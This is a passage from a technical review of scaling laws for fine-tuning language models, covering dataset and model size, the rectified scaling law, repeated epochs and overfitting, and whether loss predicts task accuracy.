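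Neither formula is reliable far outside the range of the experiments. When X is the amount of pre-training data, the multiplicative formula is Mikami and colleagues' law with a transfer gap of zero, but Barnett's fits gave gaps well above zero for most datasets. When X is model size, the same formula implies that, with enough examples, a model with 1 billion parameters would match one with 16 billion.

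### A larger model or more pre-training text

The exponent for model size was larger than the exponent for pre-training data in all nine combinations of task and method. With full fine-tuning on English–German, doubling the model removes 30% of the loss above the floor and doubling the pre-training text removes 14%. Either doubling uses the same amount of pre-training compute, although the larger model also needs more compute to fine-tune and run.

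Zhang and colleagues explain this result only with the intuition that fine-tuning relies heavily on the knowledge stored in the model. The ratio of pre-training text to model size probably also contributed. To measure the effect of pre-training data, they used 1-billion-parameter models trained on 84 to 283 tokens per parameter, while the best ratio in the Chinchilla experiments was about 20. According to pre-training scaling laws, a model so far above the best ratio should gain more from extra parameters than from extra text, even before fine-tuning.

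Zhang and colleagues also saved compute by fine-tuning checkpoints from the middle of one long pre-training run instead of completing a separate run for each amount of text, a method they acknowledge is not ideal. The learning rate had not finished falling at these checkpoints, which may have made shorter pre-training look worse. It may instead have made shorter pre-training look better, if Yano and colleagues are right that a high learning rate leaves a model easier to fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues add that translation and summarization leave little freedom in the output, and that more varied pre-training text could matter more for creative writing.

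The law predicted poorly for the largest model. Zhang and colleagues fitted the effect of model size on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and kept the 16-billion-parameter models for testing. On English–Chinese, the average error on held-out runs was 0.026 for LoRA and 0.019 for prompt tuning, compared with 0.0075 for full fine-tuning. They attribute the poor predictions to having only four model sizes for fitting the curve and to unstable pre-training of the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model, which left its loss worse than expected before fine-tuning began. LoRA and prompt tuning leave the original weights unchanged, which may have made this harder to correct.

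A third possible cause is that they tuned the learning rate and batch size only on the 1-billion-parameter model. In any case, a law that describes a model by its parameter count assumes that every model was pre-trained equally well.

### The flat start of the curve

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) also studied much smaller datasets in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*. They fully fine-tuned 30 public models, from under 100 million to about 7 billion parameters, on English–Chinese translation, on Gigaword (writing headlines for news text) and on FLAN, a mixture of many instruction tasks. Dataset size doubled at each step, from 200 to 1,638,400 examples. They searched for good learning rates and batch sizes and ran each setting three times.

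The table shows some of their results for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on translation.

| Training examples | Loss | Reduction from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.079 | |
| 400 | 3.037 | 1.4% |
| 3,200 | 2.757 | 3.8% |
| 12,800 | 2.276 | 9.7% |
| 25,600 | 1.966 | 13.6% |
| 204,800 | 1.296 | 13.7% |
| 1,638,400 | 0.929 | 8.9% |

Each doubling of the dataset lowers the loss more than the one before, until the dataset reaches tens of thousands of examples. An ordinary power law cannot fit this pattern, because on logarithmic axes its curve can only get less steep as the loss falls. A power law without a floor, fitted to the losses at 200 and 1,600 examples, would have an exponent of 0.034 and predict a loss of 2.26 at 1.6 million examples, when the real loss was 0.93. Lin and colleagues call the flat early part of the curve the pre-power phase.

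Their rectified scaling law adds one constant to the denominator:

L(D) = A/(D_l + D^b) + E

They call D_l the pre-learned data size and interpret it as what the model learned about the task in pre-training. When D^b is much smaller than D_l, new examples barely change the denominator, so the curve is nearly flat. When D^b is much larger, D_l has little effect and the curve follows the ordinary power law.

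If D_l is 100 and b is 0.5, doubling the dataset from 200 to 400 examples removes 5% of the loss above the floor, doubling it from 10,000 removes 17%, and doubling it from 1 million removes 27%. An ordinary power law with the same exponent would remove 29% with each doubling.

The formula adds D_l to D^b rather than to D, so D_l is not a number of examples, despite its name. The corresponding number of examples is D_l^(1/b), which is 10,000 here. D_l is also constant, unlike Hernandez and colleagues' effective data transferred, which grows with the fine-tuning set.

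The steepness of the new curve on logarithmic axes is

b × D^b/(D_l + D^b) × (L − E)/L.

The middle factor rises from near 0 to 1 as data grows, and the last factor falls. The curve is steepest where the two changes balance, at

D = (D_l² + A × D_l/E)^(1/(2b)).

Lin and colleagues compared this law with an older one that also has four constants. The average fitting error was 0.007 for their law and 0.036 for the older one. The improvement was large for GPT-2 and other small models but close to zero for several other models, including the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model on all three tasks. Stronger models usually left the flat phase earlier, so a team fine-tuning a capable model may never see that phase, especially on an easy task.

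The flat phase also comes after a sharp drop that the curves leave out, since a logarithmic axis cannot show zero examples. On headlines, the first 200 examples lowered GPT-2's loss from 4.15 to 2.69, a larger drop than the next 1.6 million produced, which brought it to 1.43. The first few examples probably teach the model mainly what kind of output to produce. A small dataset can also raise the loss. On translation, the loss of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 1.86 to 2.27 after training on 200 examples, and the model needed about 3,200 to do better than with none. The rectified law cannot describe this rise because the loss it predicts always falls with more data.

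The flat phase may explain some of the low exponents that Zhang and colleagues found for LoRA. On English–Chinese, their LoRA runs stopped at 100,000 examples and their full fine-tuning runs started at 1 million, so the two exponents come from different parts of the curve as well as different methods.

### Choosing a model to fine-tune

Lin and colleagues wanted to use the law to choose which model to fine-tune, since a company may have dozens of candidates and too little compute to fine-tune them all on its full dataset. Choosing the model with the lowest loss on a small sample can fail because the models' loss curves can cross as the dataset grows. On FLAN, with 200 examples, Cerebras-GPT (256 million parameters) had a loss of 3.39 and LaMini-GPT (124 million) had a loss of 4.25. With 1.6 million examples, LaMini-GPT had the lower loss, at 1.74 against 1.88.

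Their method, Accept then Stop, works as follows for each model:

1. Fine-tune the model on the largest affordable sample and record the loss.
2. Halve the sample and repeat.
3. After three points, fit a straight line to the logarithms of size and loss. Keep adding smaller samples until one falls far off the line, which suggests that it lies in the flat phase.
4. Extend the line to the full dataset to predict the final loss.

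Because each sample is half the size of the previous one, the procedure takes at most twice as much compute as the first run. The table shows how well each method's ranking correlated with the final results (1 is a perfect prediction), averaged over samples from 1/512 to 1/8 of the data.

| Selection method | FLAN | Translation | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept then Stop | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
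| Loss on the sample | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Loss before fine-tuning | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Number of parameters | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

The method forecasts with a straight line and treats the flat phase as a warning that the line may not apply. Fitting the full rectified law worked less well with the smallest samples, where the average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for the line. The forecast gets worse when every sample within the compute budget lies in the flat phase, which Lin and colleagues leave as an open problem. For picking a single good model on translation, choosing the one with the lowest loss on the sample worked about as well.

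The comparison between models is weak because loss per token depends on how each model's tokenizer splits text. T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters and learned mostly from English, had a loss of 1.25 after 200 translation examples, lower than GPT-2 after 200,000. This probably reflects how it handles Chinese characters rather than how well it translates.

The results for larger models are also strange. With 1.6 million translation examples, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters did worse (1.74) than OPT with 350 million (0.88), which uses the same tokenizer. In the Google experiments, larger models did better. Lin and colleagues tried the same four learning rates on every model above 700 million parameters, and these may have been poorly suited to the largest one. If so, model size is a better guide to performance than it appears here.

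### A test with synthetic mathematics problems

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the rectified law on much larger datasets. They used language models to write mathematics questions and answers based on web documents, then trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 100,000 to 7.4 million of these question-answer pairs. They measured the error rate on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, instead of the loss.

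An ordinary power law fitted these results poorly. The paper attributes the poor fit to the mathematics that the models had already learned in pre-training. The rectified law fitted well. From smaller runs, it also predicted the two larger models' error rates at 7.4 million examples (40.0% and 28.7%). The exponent was 0.34 for the smallest model and the same higher value for the other two.

Qin and colleagues then extended the curves from 4.5 billion tokens, their largest dataset, to 4 trillion, almost 900 times as many. At 300 billion tokens, the predicted accuracy was 80.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81.6% for the 8-billion-parameter one. At 4 trillion, the smaller model was predicted to lead, 84.4% to 83.2%. There is no obvious reason why the smaller model should have the higher ceiling, so the crossing is more likely an error in the extrapolation, even though the curves had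 forecast well over shorter distances.

A larger dataset can also be more varied. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) points out that scaling studies that generate their data also enlarge the source they generate it from. It keeps the source questions and the model that answers them fixed, to isolate the effect of generating more from the same material.

### The number and length of examples

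Zhang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues counted examples, while Qin and colleagues counted tokens. Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to take both the number and the length of examples into account. Their law is

Accuracy = A × V^b × M^g + E

where M is model size and V, the "dataset volume," is the number of examples multiplied by their average length in tokens. E is a baseline accuracy here, not a loss floor.

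One study fine-tuned four models, with 135 million to 1 billion parameters, on samples from a set of 1,530 text passages labeled for bias. Each sample contained a few long passages, many short ones, or passages of medium length, with the total amount of text kept nearly constant.

| Sample | Examples | Average length | Volume | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few long | 171 | 67.6 | 11,558 | 27.8% |
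| Medium | 347 | 33.3 | 11,545 | 29.4% |
| Many short | 455 | 25.4 | 11,570 | 29.4% |

The law cannot explain this difference because V is the total number of tokens, so for a given model the formula predicts almost the same accuracy in all three rows. Lagasse and colleagues account for the difference by fitting separate constants to each kind of sample, and they say that the exponents differ from one kind to another. But they do not report the exponents, so nobody can use the law to predict a new case. A formula with separate exponents for the number of examples and their length could represent the effect directly.

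The evidence is also thin. A difference of 1.6 percentage points across four small models could easily be noise. One class in the dataset outnumbers the other four to one, so if the test set has the same balance, always choosing the larger class would give 80% accuracy, far above any of these results. In a second experiment, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the reported volumes do not match the product of the reported numbers of examples and lengths. For the few long examples, 77.91 × 30.17 is about 2,350, but the reported volume is 11,558.

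The question is worth asking because Liu and colleagues also use solution length as their main measure of difficulty. A law that separated the number of examples from their length would help show whether difficulty itself improves learning or harder examples merely contain more text.

### Four customer tasks

O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned more recent models on data from real products. They used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. The four datasets, which they call support, leasing, security and docs, came from customers of their company, Baseten. In the main experiments, they trained each model for one pass over 5,000 examples. Later sections cover their tests of repeated passes over the data and their comparison of loss with judged quality.

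A model wrote the training outputs, and an evaluator built with the customer graded each one and explained its faults. The model then revised each output until it passed. The datasets therefore contain few wrong or contradictory answers. The results show how much adding clean examples helps, and noisier examples could help less.

For each dataset, they fitted L(N) = A/N^a + E to the six Qwen3 models, using the same training settings for every size. The last column shows the exponent for full fine-tuning when each model used its own best learning rate.

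| Dataset | Output tokens per example | LoRA exponent | Full fine-tuning exponent | Full fine-tuning, best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 167 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Leasing | 219 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Security | 998 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Docs | 3,019 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that loss falls faster with model size under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. But most of the difference disappears in the last column, while choosing the best learning rate doesn't change the LoRA exponents. The uncertainty is also large because each curve has only six models. For example, the 95% interval for LoRA on security runs from 0.16 to 0.64.

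The fitted loss floors are also uncertain. On all four datasets, the floor is slightly higher for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. If these floors were accurate, LoRA would reach a lower loss with a large enough model, but full fine-tuning had a lower or equal loss in every direct comparison.

They excluded the Llama models from the fit. At the same number of parameters, 23 of 24 Llama results lay above the Qwen3 curve, which they attribute to the different tokenizer. They also tested three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These fitted the curve best when they counted a model's size as the geometric mean of its total and active parameters. A model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active, therefore behaved roughly like an ordinary model with 10 billion.

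Baseten has a commercial interest in making fine-tuning look predictable and worth paying for. It runs AI models for companies such as Cursor and Notion, according to its 2026 job advertisement, *Post-Training Research Scientist*. Its web page for the study by O'Neill and colleagues, posted in June 2026, also advertises its training software. The study relies on private tasks identified only by labels such as "leasing."

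### Three dataset sizes

O'Neill and colleagues used Qwen3 models, LoRA and a single pass over the data in their comparison of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples, described earlier. The 20% reduction in loss was on the leasing dataset, and the 8% reduction was on the security dataset. The percentages were about the same at all three model sizes.

If the floor is zero, the exponent for leasing is −log(0.80)/log 3, or about 0.20, and the exponent for security is −log(0.92)/log 3, or about 0.08. But some of the loss is probably irreducible, which would make the true exponents higher. The next table shows how the predicted losses change with the assumed floor, with both given as percentages of the loss at 5,000 examples.

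| Assumed floor | Leasing exponent | Leasing loss at 150,000 examples | Security exponent | Security loss at 150,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.08 | 77% |
| 50% | 0.46 | 60% | 0.16 | 79% |
| 70% | 1.00 | 71% | 0.28 | 81% |

All three rows match the measured change from 5,000 to 15,000 examples. For leasing, their forecasts for ten times more data differ widely, and a higher exponent goes with a higher predicted loss because the loss has less room to fall. The higher return on leasing could come from a lower floor instead of a higher exponent. If leasing had a 70% floor and security had none, security would have the lower loss in percentage terms after enough data. The experiment is much more useful for choosing between 5,000 and 15,000 examples than for planning for 150,000.

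The equal percentage reductions at all three model sizes are consistent with the multiplicative formula with a low floor. Under the additive formula, every model's loss would fall by the same number of nats, so the larger models, which start from a lower loss, would have a larger percentage reduction. But the largest model here is only 3.5 times the size of the smallest, so the difference may be too small to detect.

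O'Neill and colleagues point out that the experiment also cannot separate the effect of more examples from that of more tokens, because the two grew together within each dataset.

### What carries over between tasks

A power law usually describes fine-tuning too, at least once the dataset is past the flat phase. It fit results on translation, summarization and instruction tasks, for models from several developers and for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. In the customer study, it also described the effect of model size on four more tasks, but the study used only three dataset sizes, which is too few to confirm a power law for the effect of dataset size.

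The data exponent differs from one fine-tuning setup to another. Zhang and colleagues found values from 0.015 to 0.15. Cutting the loss above the floor by a tenth takes twice as much data at the highest exponent and about 1,100 times as much at the lowest. Much of this range comes from the fine-tuning method, but the task also matters. With LoRA, the exponent was 0.081 on English–German and 0.025 on English–Chinese.

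Even the order of the tasks can differ between models. The table gives the average reduction in loss per doubling of the data, based on Lin and colleagues' measurements between 102,400 and 1,638,400 examples.

| Model | FLAN | Translation | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9.6% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| T5-base | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| mT5-large | 4.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |

Extra data helped GPT-2 least on headlines but helped mT5-large most on that task. A team therefore has to measure its own curve, because it cannot reuse an exponent from a published study or even assume that a task where more data helped one model will show the same benefit with another. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* measures a separate curve for each domain in a training mixture by changing the amount of data in that domain while keeping the others constant.

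Model-size exponents vary somewhat less. With full fine-tuning, they were between 0.24 and 0.52 in the Google experiments and between 0.33 and 0.51 on the customer tasks, though the intervals are wide, so the true differences could be larger.

These laws also assume that a developer stops training at a sensible point. Training on a small dataset often requires several passes, and too many passes can raise the loss on new examples. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a study of models that search for relevant documents, argues that earlier laws cannot describe this overfitting or predict the lowest loss fine-tuning can reach.

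## Repeating a fixed dataset

A law that counts distinct examples doesn't account for how often the model sees each one. In pre-training, developers have usually had enough text to need only about one epoch. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so another pass takes little compute. In *MSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) list the published recipes of nine open models, nearly all of which use two or three epochs of SFT. They estimate that SFT takes about 0.01% of OLMo 2's total training compute. Some recipes for teaching reasoning from a thousand examples or fewer use more epochs, such as s1 with five and LIMO with fifteen.

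A team that trains for four epochs on 5,000 examples processes 20,000 examples, of which 15,000 are repeats. To forecast the result, the team needs to know how many new examples would have the same effect as those repeats.

### The value of a repeated token

The usual starting point is a law for pre-training. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. In the Chinchilla formula, they replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data:

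D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. After R repeats, an additional repeated token is worth e^(−R/R*) times as much as a fresh one. The effective dataset size, D′, therefore stays below U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the distinct data, however many passes the model makes.

The table applies the formula to 100 million distinct tokens, the smallest of the fixed datasets they used to compare model sizes and epochs.

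| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million | 100% |
| 2 | 200 million | 197 million | 97% |
| 4 | 400 million | 372 million | 85% |
| 8 | 800 million | 659 million | 65% |
| 16 | 1.6 billion | 1.05 billion | 38% |
| 64 | 6.4 billion | 1.58 billion | 2% |

Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. In the largest test, a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. Some developers repeat selected data more times. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), Phi-4 improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic text, and the OLMo 3 recipe limits each domain to between four and seven passes.

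The formula cannot describe overfitting because effective data never falls, so the predicted loss never rises. The real loss did rise partway through some runs, including those with 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that better regularization (techniques that discourage memorization) could prevent this.

### Overfitting and model size

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest version is

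L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the third term, but the last term grows with every repeat. It grows faster for a larger model or a smaller dataset. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best number of passes:

1 + R = [bB × U^(1−b)/(P × N)]^(1/(1+b))

With b = 0.37, the value in the refitted Chinchilla law, doubling the model size cuts the best number of passes by about 40%, and doubling the amount of distinct data raises it by about 38%.

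A version of the law with more constants fits better, and in it each additional pass over the data does more harm than the one before. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended in 2023 that extra compute go mainly to more epochs, whereas the newer law implies using larger models and fewer epochs. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the 2023 law led to a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The newer law led to one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, which reached 17.7.

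The harm from repetition also depends on the training settings. Weight decay, a form of regularization, shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the fitted penalty by about 70%. Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit in a 257-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens. Its loss fell from 3.88 nats with standard weight decay to 3.42 when they used strong weight decay and retuned the learning rate and number of epochs.

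Xu and colleagues therefore modeled the lowest loss that a well-tuned run can reach, leaving the number of passes out of the formula. Their SoftQ law builds on the theory that models learn separate skills in order of frequency:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here α describes how quickly skills become rarer, and ρ sets how sharply the main limit switches from model size to data. In the experiments, going from 100 to 400 million distinct tokens lowered the loss more in larger models, because a small model cannot make full use of the additional text. The SoftQ law predicts this difference, but the Chinchilla formula does not.

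Several laws fitted to results from 100, 200 and 300 million tokens were used to predict the loss at 400 million for five model sizes. The typical error was 0.006 nats for SoftQ, 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.033 for the law of Muennighoff and colleagues. For a model of unlimited size, the fitted SoftQ law has a data exponent of 0.125, so doubling the distinct data removes about 8% of the loss above the floor. The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and all the models started from random weights.

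### Mixing scarce data with general text

A model can tolerate more repeats of a small dataset if the rest of its training text is new. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The main experiments mixed a limited amount of German text with plentiful English text and measured the loss on German.

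The number of passes over the German text is its share of the mixture times the total training tokens, divided by the number of distinct German tokens. For a model with 539 million parameters trained on about 54 billion tokens, with 50 million distinct German tokens available, the best share was 1.9%, or about 20 passes. In general, the best number of passes rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss.

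Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance to the steady supply of fresh English text. In their law, the value of German tokens levels off with repetition, as in the 2023 formula, while English tokens keep their full value. They studied only pre-training, so the figure of 15 to 20 may not hold for fine-tuning. However, Kotha and Liang also found that mixing general web text into fine-tuning improved results.

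Small trials are misleading because the number of repetitions depends on the training budget. A trial that uses the same mixture as the final run but a tenth of the tokens repeats the scarce data only a tenth as often. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) gives this as a reason the best mixture in a small experiment may not be the best in the full run.

### Two epochs on customer tasks

O'Neill and colleagues tested repetition directly in fine-tuning. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen3 and one Llama, on 5,000 examples from each of their four customer tasks for one, two, four or eight epochs, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They ran each epoch count separately, with its own learning-rate schedule.

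Validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs in every combination and then rose. By eight epochs it had risen by 40–120% on the tasks labeled harder. Yet the scores from each task's automated judge held steady or improved through eight epochs.

General instruction-following got worse with more epochs in about half the combinations. On IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the Qwen3 model fully fine-tuned on the support task scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Scores stayed flat for models fine-tuned on information-extraction tasks, where they were already low.

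They then compared repeated examples with fresh ones, using LoRA on three of the tasks. For the same total number of examples processed, training on 10,000 distinct examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. The pre-training law would predict a much smaller improvement, since it treats two passes over 5,000 examples as equivalent to about 9,840 fresh ones.

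Even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs always gave a higher loss than the better of one and two epochs. In five of six cases, training on 15,000 examples for two epochs gave the lowest loss.

In fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters overfitted more than the 8-billion-parameter models, whereas the pre-training studies found that larger models overfit sooner. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the smaller model reaches the limit of what it can learn from the data earlier. The penalty term N/U therefore needs a new test before it is applied to fine-tuning.

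### The lowest loss in a long run

If a developer always stops at the lowest validation loss, the number of epochs drops out of the scaling law. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* takes this approach for document search. It covers 35 combinations of model size and dataset size, with BERT models and 5,000 to 320,000 query–document pairs. Each run continued until the model overfitted. The lowest loss followed

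L(N, U) = 100.28/(N^0.16 × U^0.21)

with a fitted floor of zero. Doubling the number of distinct pairs lowers the best loss by about 14%. For BERT-Medium, the formula implies that 64 times as much data multiplies the loss by 0.42, which matches the measured fall from 1.108 to 0.463.

The law explained 99% of the variation in the results, compared with 96% for a formula that adds the effects of model size and data. It implies that extra data helps larger models less, as does the multiplicative formula that Zhang and colleagues preferred. SoftQ implies the reverse for pre-training. These losses measure how well a model picks out the right document, so the law's constants do not apply to text generation.

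### Many epochs on long chains of thought

Accuracy on reasoning problems can keep improving long after two epochs. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models on long worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied how many of those examples were distinct. The table shows average accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

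| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For all three models, sixteen passes over 3,200 examples gave more than twice the accuracy of one pass over 51,200. The learning rate was the one that worked best for the single pass, so the comparison did not favor repetition. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions, and the two Qwen models then got worse.

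Much of the benefit of repetition may come from the model learning to finish its answers. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Its GPQA score after one epoch was 11.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition mainly brings out abilities the model already has, but they leave the cause open.

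New examples still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. In a separate experiment with solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the dataset from 400 to 1,600 examples raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%, with 16 epochs of training in both cases. With solutions from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the same increase in data raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model trained for 640 updates. The model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight passes over about 2,500 examples, and 48.0% after one pass over about 20,000. It scored highest, at 66.0%, after eight passes over all 20,000, but that run used larger batches and so processed eight times as many examples.

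Repetition can also do harm that appears only after further training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained LoRA adapters on a 9-billion-parameter model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, one on 579 solutions repeated about eight times each and another on 4,480 solutions used once each. With either adapter, the model solved about 95% of test problems. After one more epoch of training on everyday instructions, accuracy fell to 86.0% with the adapter trained on repeated solutions but stayed at 94.8% with the other.

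A third adapter was trained on the same 579 problems about eight times each, but with a different solution every time, and its accuracy stayed at 95.0%. The damage therefore came from repeating the same text, not from the small number of problems. Merging the original adapter into the model and training a new one also prevented the drop in accuracy in this test, but not in a harsher one.

### Loss, accuracy and training budget

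The results on customer tasks and on long chains of thought conflict less than they seem to. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise with more epochs, even as accuracy improved. The 12 comparisons in which fresh examples did better on the customer tasks measured only loss. O'Neill and colleagues also scored their larger-data runs with the task judges, but on just 50 examples each, too few to show clearly whether fresh or repeated data gave better answers.

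The data and the starting models may explain part of the difference. The customer outputs averaged at most about 3,000 tokens, while the reasoning examples could run to 10,000, and the models had to learn when to stop. One pass may be enough to learn the format of a short report but not how to end a long solution.

The experiments also differ in their number of updates. In the main customer experiment, more epochs meant more updates, so the damage to instruction-following could come from longer training instead of repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates equal and found that repeating 200 examples harmed MMLU scores less than a single pass over a larger set. However, MMLU is a multiple-choice test and may miss a decline in instruction-following. In one eight-epoch test by O'Neill and colleagues, keeping the learning rate constant instead of lowering it also reduced the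 IFEval score from 0.39 to 0.15, with almost no change in loss.

Two epochs over a fixed dataset is a reasonable starting point for getting low loss on short outputs. For long reasoning, stopping at the lowest validation loss could give up much of the possible accuracy. In both cases, collecting more good examples can still help, even if the model sees each one several times.

### Repetition and difficulty

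None of these studies sorted examples by difficulty and measured how quickly repeats of easy and hard ones lose their value. The closest evidence is a comparison of whole datasets by Koh and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on an equal mixture of ten question-answering datasets. Accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on AQUA-RAT (algebra problems) and after 2.75 on SciQ (science questions). They did not measure difficulty, and the datasets also differ in subject and format.

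The best number of epochs for a dataset also depends on the other data in the mixture. When Koh and colleagues removed the first dataset to overfit, the best number of epochs for the remaining nine shifted by an average of 0.91. An experiment on difficulty would therefore have to train on easy and hard examples separately, or keep the rest of the mixture the same.

Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 examples, and it scored 29.3% on GPQA when the training solutions had wrong final answers and 23.4% when they had correct ones. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may have been more useful to learn from, but they did not compare correct and wrong solutions to equally hard problems.

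## Whether loss predicts task performance

Most scaling laws for fine-tuning predict loss, but a team usually wants to know how many problems its model will solve or how good its answers will be. Such a forecast first predicts loss from resources such as examples, parameters and compute, then predicts accuracy or judged quality from that loss. Even a very accurate law for loss is of little use if the second prediction is unreliable.

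### Low loss and wrong answers

By the definition of loss, a model reproduces a particular answer of T tokens with probability e^(−T × loss), where loss is averaged over the answer's tokens. The table shows this probability for a short and a long answer.

| Loss per token | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% |
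| 0.005 | 95% | 61% |

Halving the loss from 0.10 to 0.05 nats makes the model much more likely to get the short answer right, but on a test of 100 long answers it would still be expected to get fewer than one right. Further halvings raise the long-answer score quickly, so a smooth fall in loss can look like a sudden jump in ability. Real accuracy is higher than in the table because a correct solution can be worded in many ways.

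Loss can also fall without the model improving on the token that decides the answer. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, one of which decides the answer, and the model gives the correct token at that step a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one a higher probability. If training raises the probability of each of the other 199 tokens from 0.95 to 0.99 but leaves this one unchanged, the average loss per token falls by about two thirds, from 0.063 to 0.022 nats. The model still gets the answer wrong if it always writes its most likely token.

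Scores on multiple-choice tests can improve while validation loss gets worse, because the model only has to prefer the correct option to the others. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this in ordinary language models that were overfitting. Their loss on general text rose, but the gap in loss between correct and wrong options kept widening. Changes in loss also didn't match changes in quality over repeated epochs of fine-tuning, as described in the previous section.

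### Translation scores

Loss and task performance can disagree after fine-tuning even without overfitting. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pre-trained 3-billion-parameter models on web text in English, German, French, Romanian or a mixture of two of these. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pre-training to translate from English, then measured downstream loss and BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

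Downstream loss followed a power law in the amount of pre-training data, p. For BLEU they proposed a different law:

BLEU = (log(A × p^a))^b

Both laws fitted well when the pre-training text was half English and half the target language. In these runs, more fine-tuning data also improved both measures.

The exception was English-to-French translation after pre-training on English alone. With 42 million or 210 million tokens of translation data, the loss kept falling along its power law as the amount of English text grew, but BLEU followed its own law only up to a point, then fluctuated and sometimes fell. The same happened after pre-training on German alone or Romanian alone, but not after pre-training on French alone. In the cases where it happened, the loss didn't show when more pre-training text stopped improving the translations.

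Isik and colleagues attribute the break to a poor match between the pre-training text and the task. However, a poor match did not always cause a break. English-to-German translation followed both laws even after pre-training on only French or only Romanian text, with no English or German. Part of the explanation may be that loss scores each token after the correct preceding tokens, whereas a model that translates has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. The experiments did not test this.

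Isik and colleagues recommend fitting a scaling law directly to the translation score. If no curve fits, the pre-training text is probably a poor match for the task.

### The case for predictability

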